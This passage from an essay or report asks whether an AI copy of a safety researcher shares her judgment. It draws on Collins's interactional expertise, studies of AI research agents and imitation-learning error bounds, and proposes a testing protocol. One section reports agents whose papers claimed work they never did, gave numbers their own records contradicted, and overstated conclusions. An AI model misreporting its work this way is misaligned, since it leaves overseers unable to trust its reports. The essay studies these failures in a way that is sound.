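The specialists scored Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The astronomer who did best had relied on seminars, papers read for committees and semi-popular articles. The social scientists who didn't know Collins's work gave everyone nearly the same mark. Two more physicists, from unrelated specialties, marked the answers later. One gave everybody between 17 and 19. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins 19. This puzzled Collins, who suspected that the marker was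 responding to style.

The samples are tiny, and Collins was testing his own theory on himself. Still, this is a better test than most tests on copied individuals, because the comparison groups show that the questions were too hard for intelligent outsiders.

### Two kinds of expertise

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, calls what he had *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in the spoken language of a field, gained through long conversation with its specialists. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to advance the field by doing its experiments, calculations or other work.

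Collins argues that the fluency is real understanding rather than bluffing, and that it allows someone to make sound technical judgments. The manager of a large scientific project chooses between technologies without having built any of them. A peer reviewer assesses work that relies on techniques the reviewer has rarely practised. Even a specialist practises only one or two of a field's many techniques and learns about the rest by talking to colleagues.

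If Collins is right, his case partly supports the laboratory's wish to rely on a copy of a safety researcher. Research judgment includes telling good arguments from bad ones, and he claims that a fluent outsider can often do that. A copy with his kind of expertise could be a useful reviewer even if it could never carry out a project.

But Collins also proposes the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person with the fullest interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that uses only language. If the hypothesis is right, no written test, however difficult, could show that a copy can do the research, because someone who could only talk about the research would pass too.

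Collins offers the hypothesis as a bold conjecture, but one of his experiments shows that people can talk convincingly about an ability they lack. Blind people posed as sighted while sighted people questioned them, and sighted people posed as blind while blind people questioned them. The blind succeeded 86 percent of the time and the sighted 13 percent. Blind people spend their lives listening to people who can see, so they know how the sighted talk about seeing, even though they can't do it.

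### What his critics say

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans defend the ban on mathematics by arguing that physicists don't calculate in meetings or when they referee papers. The reviewer replies that physicists spend much of their time reading, thinking, analysing data and getting equipment to work, and that a sociologist interested in conversations will tend to undervalue this work. The review also complains that Collins and Evans generalise from one case.

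The reviewer adds that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The later test gives Collins some support, because his marks separated the specialists from everyone else, while one of the two physicists from unrelated fields marked almost at random. But marking short answers is much easier than refereeing a paper, where experience of handling data would help.

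The objection about mathematics is harder to answer, and it applies to laboratory research too. If the testers leave out every question that takes real work, because the researcher is busy or the judges have only ten minutes, they remove the questions most likely to reveal that a copy can't do the research.

Philosophers including Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger raise a different objection, that understanding depends on having a body and acting in the world, so talk can't be enough. The debate was partly about a woman called Madeleine, who was severely disabled from birth but became fluent through conversation. The philosophers answered that she still had a body with a front and a back. Collins responds that if such a minimal body is enough, people can learn nearly everything practical by talking. He concedes that a community needs members who do the work, since otherwise there would be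 no expert talk to learn.

A copy also learns mostly from text, a disadvantage Collins didn't have. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published a paper linking them to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable, but Weber's credibility had fallen so far that specialists ignored it. Someone who knew the field only from its journals could have taken it for a major discovery. Similarly, a copy built from a researcher's publications would lack information about which colleagues' results she quietly discounts.

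### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

Studies of AI-written research proposals also show that a system can sound right without being able to make progress. None of the systems copied a particular person, so the results concern what language models can do in general.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas that reviewers liked on paper led to good research. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them, and scored the AI ideas higher. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 by the model and 19 by people, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the main method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without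 knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to work better than they did in the experiments. The AI ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but with 43 projects that final difference isn't statistically significant.

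The people who carried out the AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 on average, compared with 113), which might explain a little of the fall. But reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their work as faithful to the original ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. A more lasting finding is that expert scores given before the work were, in most cases, only weakly related to the scores given after it, so a panel that reads a copy's recommendations can't be expected to know which ones will succeed.

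A comparison with newer models found a similar pattern. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. Eleven reviewers also read 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing the source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success.

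Proposals from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but their expected success was about 9 points lower. This comparison rests on only 16 of the model's proposals, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Hindsight may explain some of the gap, because a published paper usually describes an idea that worked well enough for its authors to finish it, while a proposal describes one that nobody has tried. "Expected success" is also only a reader's forecast, and the results of Si and colleagues give reason to distrust such forecasts. Most of the six models were small or fast versions, so stronger models might do better.

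The team also measured how often the proposals contained the same ideas as the 2026 papers. The proposals matched the human papers only 18 percent as often as the human papers matched one another. The matches were much more common on problems and motives than on methods. In one example, a human paper and an AI proposal both aimed to help a model of the physical world adapt to a changing environment. The researchers updated a small part of the network as new data came in, while the proposal left the network unchanged and had it look up stored observations.

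Of the six models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the human ideas most often, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest, at 22.5 overall compared with 36 to 47 for the others. A model can therefore resemble researchers more closely than other models do and still propose worse research. These models were compared with a whole community, but a laboratory that chose a copy of one person by similarity alone could also end up with a model that proposes worse research.

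### Carrying a project through

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out whole research projects rather than only propose them. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS machine learning conference but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, with $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

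The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data, the unclear writing and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence.

Both authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents' problems started when experiments failed. In the project on changing data, the agent tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within fourteen hours based on small tests, and spent most of the remaining time writing a paper that claimed no such detector could work. In the other project, the agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

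If the laboratory had tested these agents as copies of the two authors by asking each for a research plan, the agents might well have passed, since their plans looked like the authors' own. They began to go wrong after the planning stage, when a question-and-answer test would already have ended.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced the design. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though this agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mainly on artificial changes.

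Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) included newer models in a larger study, *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas for following up their own papers, and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea. None of the 135 papers met every condition, although the agents knew the conditions in advance. An honesty check found problems in 114 papers, most often because a paper claimed work that the agent never did or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing that check.

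The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so its own good result needs an independent check. But the study shows a danger for a laboratory that only reads what a copy writes, because many of these faults could not have been found from the finished paper without the records behind it.

### How small differences add up

A project involves many decisions, so even a copy that nearly always decides as the researcher would may reach a different result. If the copy has a 98 percent chance of agreeing with her on each decision, independently of the others, its chance of matching her on all the decisions in a 100-decision project is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent.

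| Agreement per decision | No divergence in 10 decisions | In 30 decisions | In 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

None of the copies in the studies described so far came close to matching a person's choices 98 percent of the time. A copy that matched 80 percent of them would get through even ten decisions without departing from the person's choices in only about one project in nine.

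Real decisions are rarely independent. Suppose a copy always agrees with her on nine projects out of ten but on only 80 percent of the decisions in the tenth. Its average agreement is still 98 percent, but at least 90 percent of projects contain no divergence. The laboratory would want to know what was different about the tenth project. A divergence is also not necessarily a mistake. If she would change 2 percent of her own decisions when facing them again, she would rarely repeat a hundred-decision project exactly either.

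How much a divergence costs depends on what follows it. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to act as an expert does, have studied this in detail. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, because each action changes the situations the imitator will face next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as:

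J(copy) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a project with T decisions, where each decision costs between 0 and 1. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the copy decides differently from the original, averaged over the situations the *original* gets into.

The T² appears because an early mistake can lead to errors in every later decision. The copy has T chances to diverge from the original, and after diverging it may face up to T decisions in situations its training never covered. Suppose the copy has a 2 percent chance of diverging at each decision, and every decision from the first divergence onwards counts as one error. The expected number of errors is about 1 over ten decisions and about 57 over a hundred, although the project is only ten times as long. If each divergence counted as only one error and did no further damage, the expected number over a hundred decisions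 would be 2.

The bound describes the worst case. With ε at 0.02 and T at 100, it allows an extra loss of 200, but the total loss over 100 decisions can't exceed 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore writes the limit as the smaller of T and εT². This means 98 percent agreement alone doesn't guarantee anything about performance on a long project.

The definition of ε also shows a weakness in the laboratory's test. The thirty questions come from the researcher's field as she and her colleagues see it, so they measure how the copy behaves in situations she would get into. They provide no evidence of what it would do halfway through a project it has already taken in a direction she would never have chosen.

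### When feedback corrects mistakes

Errors needn't compound if somebody can recover from them. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong decision could add to the total if the original took over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, then 100 decisions with a 2 percent error rate would add at most 6.

But this bound uses a different error rate, measured in the situations that the *copy* gets into. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, is designed to keep that rate low. The imitator acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds her answers to the training data and retrains the imitator. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play *Super Mario Bros.* To use it on a copied researcher, the developer would let the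 copy run projects and ask the researcher for the next step at points along the way, including after choices she thinks foolish. She would have to spend a lot of time on projects she would never have started.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later gave a more encouraging result for imitators that learn only from recordings of an expert, by a method close to the one developers use to train language models. It proved that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator can represent the single rule behind all her decisions, the chance that it departs from her anywhere in a project depends on how many complete projects it has seen, not on how long they are. The imitator's expected loss in performance then grows only in proportion to T, rather than T².

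A researcher's papers don't meet these conditions. They record few of her decisions and almost none of the situations in which she made them. She would also sometimes decide differently on another day. Foster and colleagues show that the T² growth is unavoidable in general for experts who vary in this way, though imitators can avoid it when mistakes are recoverable.

Research supplies some feedback without her help. If a program crashes or an experiment gives an impossible number, the copy can fix the fault before it does more damage. This works when the mistake shows up soon, the copy responds well to it, and it is easy to undo. But a dataset too small to settle the question may produce no warning.

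The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied repaired nearly every technical fault because a crashed machine is impossible to overlook. They also got feedback on their research from their own AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach, which shows that a copy can receive accurate criticism and still continue with the wrong approach.

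### When the base model deserves the credit

A successful project can also mislead the laboratory into concluding that a copy of the researcher has her judgment. Suppose the copy completes 12 of 20 new projects to a standard that her peers accept, and the same base model, with none of her data, completes 11. Her data then contributed almost nothing that the test could detect.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had no data about the authors, yet they proposed initial hypotheses similar to the authors' own. If someone had first trained the agents on the authors' papers, this resemblance would have looked like evidence of transfer.

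The confusion is most likely on tasks with a clear score, because language models are already very good at many of them. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents outperformed human experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. A copy that did well on such tasks would probably have succeeded through general ability and a lot of trial and error. On open-ended work, where her judgment would matter most, the evidence so far mostly shows agents failing. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a milder form of this weakness, with two AI reviewers rating five papers by autonomous agents high on correctness but low on novelty and clarity.

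A laboratory that only wants good research might not care where the ability came from. But the laboratory in the example chose a copy because it trusted the researcher, and that trust is misplaced if the base model is making the decisions.

Success also doesn't show that the copy decided as she would have. It might solve a problem with a method she would have rejected, or by running a thousand experiments where she would have thought of a single one that was enough. The laboratory would have a useful result, but no evidence about what the copy would do on a problem where it wanted her for her caution.

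### The original may not have an answer yet

All these comparisons assume that the researcher has an answer for the copy to match. She often won't have an answer to a new problem until she has worked on it for weeks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, human researchers began with ideas like the agents' and spent months getting from those ideas to their finished papers. A copy that matched their first ideas would have reproduced only the start of their thinking.

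Suppose the researcher writes down what she would do about each of 20 new problems, works on them for a while, and then changes her mind about eight. The copy agrees with 17 of her first answers but only 11 of her later ones, so its score depends on when the testers ask her. Comparing it with her later answers is fair only if it also sees what she learned from the work, since nobody can expect it to predict the result of an experiment. If it sees the same results and still keeps to her first answers, it has failed to copy the way she learns from evidence.

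Her views will also keep changing after the laboratory has built the copy. In his later test, Collins gave an outdated reason for building a detector underground, and was sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He had learned that shifting air masses disturb the mirrors by changing the gravitational pull on them, and that a shallow tunnel would prevent this. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground matter more and that a detector has to go much deeper to avoid them. Collins had missed the change because he no longer spent his time among physicists. A copy that nobody updates will likewise go on giving the researcher's old answers.

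## What test would separate judgment from style?

The laboratory needs a test that a copy with only the researcher's style and stated views would fail. It must compare what she and the copy decide, and rule out other reasons they might agree. None of the studies described so far did all of this, but most of the parts already exist, and recent guidance on evaluating AI systems helps with the general method.

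NIST, the US government's standards institute, observes that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measured, which may only be accuracy at answering maths problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53 percent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Official guidance offers limited help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results out of its best-practice document. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance on automated benchmarks and acknowledges that such benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation.

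### Stating the claim

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the quality being tested precisely, saying what it excludes and measuring its parts separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, adds that testers should state the population, the procedure and the decision that the result will inform. The laboratory might write: "On deception-detection problems that her writings don't cover, the copy makes the choices she would make, for her reasons, more often than a system built without her data. We will use the result to decide whether the copy may choose among small projects." This definition would exclude restating her published views, writing like her and knowing more than she does.

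*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for grading studies. To earn the top grade for construct validity, a study must distinguish the quality it measures from related ones and address alternative explanations such as memorization and pattern matching. By that standard, a test of whether a model has the person's judgment must distinguish that judgment from her style, her stated views, the base model's general ability and the outlook she shares with her field.

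### Problems from after a cutoff

The builder makes the copy using only what the person wrote before some date, say the end of 2024, and the testers take problems from her later work. The copy then can't simply repeat an answer from its corpus.

Two recent benchmarks use strict date cutoffs to test predictions of what a scientist will do next. *MUSES* (2026) gives a retrieval system the papers a researcher published before a certain date. The system then ranks older literature by how likely it is to shape the next paper the researcher leads. In one task from *PreScience* (2026), an AI agent predicts a researcher's next co-authors, with search tools that return only work published up to the cutoff.

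Testers could borrow these precautions, but forecasts of this kind can succeed by assuming that people carry on as before. The *PreScience* instructions to the agent even state that most future co-authors are people the researcher has already worked with. A copy could likewise predict much of her next project by assuming that it continues her last one. The testers should therefore add a control that always picks the option closest to her latest paper. They should also include projects she considered and turned down, because her judgment includes knowing which problems not to pursue.

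Even if the corpus has a cutoff date, the base model's general training data may include her later papers. The testers can choose a base model whose training ended before the cutoff, but this rules out the newest models. When Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with papers from 2026, two of their six models had been trained before those papers appeared. The older models matched more of the human ideas than the newer ones did, so exposure doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. Exposure could matter more when the right answer is in a single paper by one person.

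The testers can also prompt the base model for her findings and drop any problem whose outcome it states correctly. This check is imperfect because a model may have picked up related information that it can't recite. The safest problems are ones she is working on now and hasn't discussed in public.

### Her sealed answers

For each new problem, the researcher reads a two-page brief and writes down her choice, her reasons, her confidence and what finding would change her mind. Someone outside the project keeps her answers until the copy has finished. Otherwise she might drift towards a persuasive answer from the copy, or the testers might adjust the prompt until the copy agreed with her. The testers should also fix the number of attempts in advance, since the Dennett copy had 22 attempts at one question.

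She can't do this for problems she has already worked on, because she knows how they turned out and may misremember what she first thought. For those, the testers need dated records such as grant proposals, notes and emails.

After the copy answers, the testers can give it her reasons without her choice and ask it again. If its choice changes to match hers, it can apply her reasons but had not worked out which ones would persuade her. That would strengthen the case for training the next copy on recordings of her decisions.

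### Rankings, forecasts and flaws

Testers should ask the person and the model for more than a paragraph of advice. Both could rank four possible next steps, estimate the chance that an experiment will work, and look for the mistake in an argument. The model can't improve a ranking or a probability by sounding like the person, and the testers can later check both sets of forecasts against the results to see whose were better.

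Using several kinds of question also protects against a result that depends on the format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in the same order. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept did. Accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

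The method adapts a 1959 design by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who measured every trait by every method and compared the correlations. The laboratory could do something similar with a dozen differently built copies of the researcher. It would score them on rankings, forecasts and finding flaws, and have her colleagues rate how much each copy's prose sounds like her. If the same copies do best on all three tasks, the tasks probably measure something in common. But if the copies that do best are always the ones that sound most like her, the tasks haven't separated judgment from style.

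*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the risk that a test covers only the part of an ability that AI makes easier, and the related risk that fluent, wordy answers raise the scores. Rankings and forecasts avoid the second risk but not the first, because they don't show whether the copy can think of a good option that nobody offered it. The testers therefore still need some written proposals.

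### Rewriting the prose

Before anyone compares written answers, another model or a person should rewrite them all in the same plain prose, so that wording can't account for a match. In *TIGER*, Gu and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep any justified uncertainty, but acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether the rewriting preserved the content.

That check matters because style and reasoning are hard to separate. If the researcher writes "I'd be mildly surprised if this worked", she may be giving a forecast of about 30 percent, and a rewriter that cuts the phrase as a mannerism removes the forecast. A rewriter can also add reasoning. If she skips a step that specialists would take for granted, the rewriter may add it to both her text and the model's, making two different arguments look the same.

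She should read the rewritten versions of some of her own answers and mark anything the rewriting removed or added. The testers can check that her style is gone by using questions on which she and a colleague made the same recommendation for the same reasons. If people who know her can still pick out her rewritten answers, some of her style remains. Neither check is perfect, so the main result should rest on rankings and forecasts, which need no rewriting.

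### Controls

The base model should answer every problem with the same brief and tools but none of the person's data, to show how much of the copy's agreement with the person comes from general ability. The builder should also copy a colleague, using the same method and a similar amount of text, to show how much comes from having any specialist's papers to work from.

The test needs two controls, one with random authors' papers and one with no papers, because a single control can mislead. In Gu and colleagues' benchmark of 217 researchers, giving the model a researcher's earlier papers seemed to help when compared with giving it random authors' papers, but made little difference when compared with giving it none.

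The choice of colleague affects the result. A close co-author shares many of the researcher's views, so her copy may beat the co-author's only narrowly, even if it has learned a lot about her. A colleague from a distant specialty makes the comparison too easy. A reasonable choice is whoever the laboratory would ask if she were unavailable.

*TIGER* includes a control of this kind, but only with language models in the role of researcher. The team used three language models as judges and trained a separate idea-writing model on each judge's taste. Each judge then compared ideas from its own idea-writer with ideas from the other two, all rewritten in a neutral style. The judges preferred ideas from their own writer in 63 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the pairing, with 30 comparisons per pairing. Tastes can therefore differ enough for such a control to detect, at least among language models.

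A human colleague should also try to predict her choices, much as friends played the impostor in the Personal Imitation Game. If the colleague predicts them much better than the copy does, the copy missed something personal that could be learned, and the laboratory might do better to ask the colleague. The testers should also run a deliberately spoiled copy, as Colby did with PARRY, perhaps one that has her style but chooses at random. If that copy scores well, the scoring is flawed.

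Finally, the researcher should answer some of the problems again about six weeks later, without looking at her first answers, to measure her own consistency.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose the testers run this protocol with 200 problems. Each problem offers two next steps, so guessing would match her choice half the time.

| Who answers | Agreement with her first choices |
|---|---|
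| The researcher, six weeks later | 80% |
| Her copy | 70% |
| The colleague's copy | 69% |
| The base model | 66% |

The copy reaches 88 percent of her own consistency (70 divided by 80), and the laboratory could truthfully report that. But by the same calculation, the base model, which has none of her data, reaches 83 percent, and the copy of another person reaches 86 percent.

Her copy matched her answers 20 points more often than guessing did. The base model scored 16 points above guessing, and a copy built from a colleague's papers scored 19, so only the last point could come from anything particular to her. A larger gain was possible, because when she answered the questions a second time, she matched her first answers 11 points more often than the colleague's copy did.

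Even the one-point difference is doubtful. Suppose the two copies choose differently on 30 of the 200 problems. Her copy then matches her choice on 16 of these and the colleague's copy on the other 14. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in the colleague's favour to 6 in hers. The testers therefore can't rule out a personal part, but even at the top of that range it is less than a third of the 20 points. To detect a true difference of one point reliably, they would need about 11,800 problems, which at 45 minutes each would take her more than four years of full-time work.

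Her copy could instead have scored 76 percent and the colleague's copy 62 percent. If they had disagreed on 60 problems, hers would have been right on 44 and the colleague's on 16. A split that uneven would be hard to explain unless her copy had learned something from her data about how she chooses.

### Planted flaws

A copy can match many of the researcher's choices by picking whatever sounds sensible, even if it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Zhong and colleagues cite recent work in which language models acting as judges rated unsound ideas as sound. To test for this, a specialist takes 40 sound, unpublished arguments and adds one mistake to each of 20. The researcher and the copy each review all 40 without knowing how many are flawed.

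The sound arguments matter as much as the flawed ones. Suppose she finds 15 of the 20 mistakes and objects to 3 of the sound arguments, while the copy finds 16 mistakes but objects to 12 sound arguments. If the test counted only the mistakes found, the copy would look slightly better than she does, even though it raised four times as many false alarms.

The test should include mistakes that any specialist would catch, such as testing a detector on its own training data, and mistakes that she is unusually quick to notice, such as using a detector that responds to the length of an answer. If her copy catches more of the second kind than the controls do, in settings unlike those she has written about, it has learned something about how she thinks.

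The most direct way to separate judgment from style is to change who seems to have written an argument. Testers give the copy some flawed arguments in the person's style and some sound ones in the style of a rival she often criticises, then the same arguments in plain prose. If the copy accepts a flawed argument because it sounds like her, it is relying on style. She should review the same versions, because she may also be more lenient towards her own style.

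### Carrying out some of the projects

Everything so far measures agreement with the researcher, but the copy could share her mistakes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes between evidence based on related measures and evidence of *predictive* validity, which shows whether a score predicts performance in real use. Getting evidence of predictive validity requires doing some of the research.

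The laboratory should randomly pick ten of the 30 problems on which her copy and the colleague's copy disagreed, and carry out both recommendations for each, because projects that every system recommends won't show what her data contributed. The teams shouldn't know which system recommended their project. The 20 projects would take one person roughly a year at about 100 hours each, as in Si and colleagues' study of AI and human ideas.

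At fixed points during each project, the researcher and both copies would see the same results and write down what to do next. This would test the kind of later decisions where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong. Ten pairs of projects are too few to detect a modest difference in quality, but they might reveal a copy that chooses good projects and then mismanages them.

### Her time and her changes of mind

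The 200 problems would take her 150 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and few researchers have 200 suitable problems. The testers can save her time by running the copies first. Suppose her copy and the colleague's disagree on 60 of 400 problems. If she answers those 60, the testers learn as much about the difference between the two copies as if she had answered all 400. Her copy would have to match her on at least 39 of the 60 for the testers to distinguish the result from a coin toss. She should also answer a random 40 of the remaining problems, so that the testers can estimate overall agreement, and she mustn't know which problems the copies disagreed on.

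The problems that are easiest to write for the set of 400 may not resemble the ones the laboratory will ask. Bean and colleagues found that 39 percent of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenient material. They give the example of an exam taken without calculators, for which the examiners chose numbers that kept the arithmetic easy. Good results on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The laboratory should therefore draw its problems at random from the decisions it expects to face.

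Her views will also have changed since the cutoff. If she now chooses differently from a copy built on her work up to 2024, the copy may be inaccurate, or it may match how she would have chosen then. To help tell which, the builder can make a second copy from everything she has written to date and test both on problems that neither corpus covers. If the newer copy agrees with her more often, some of the older copy's errors probably arose because it was out of date. The testers can also show her and the copy the same surprising result and compare how much each forecast changes. If the copy starts with her outdated opinion but revises it as she would, that is good evidence that it has learned how she reasons.

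### What if the laboratory only wants good judgment?

For safety research, it may not matter whose judgment the copy has, as long as the judgment is good. If so, a base model that correctly disagrees with the researcher is better than a copy that shares her mistakes. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding first whether a claim is about a criterion, which testers can observe, or about a construct. Saying that the copy's projects succeed is a claim about a criterion, while saying that it has her judgment is a claim about a construct.

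If the laboratory wants only success, it can drop much of the protocol. It no longer needs her retest, and it might use the colleague's copy instead of hers. The testers keep the planted flaws, forecasts and completed projects, but score them against what turned out to be true. The laboratory would spend most of its money on projects and compare her copy with the best ordinary model available.

A research community's choices could serve as a rough substitute for success. In the blind reviews that Zhong and colleagues ran, AI proposals fared worst when no human paper shared their ideas, so most departures from the community seem to have been weak ideas rather than neglected opportunities. But a test that rewards agreement will also penalise the rare departure that turns out to be right, which may be the kind a safety laboratory values most.

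Scoring by success is difficult because some of the most important answers come late. Nobody can check now whether a method for detecting deception will work on models that don't exist yet. On such questions the laboratory has to rely on the researcher's record, which is a reason to trust a copy only if the copy decides as she does. The laboratory could therefore score by results when an experiment can settle the matter within weeks, and use the personal test for decisions whose results it can't wait for.
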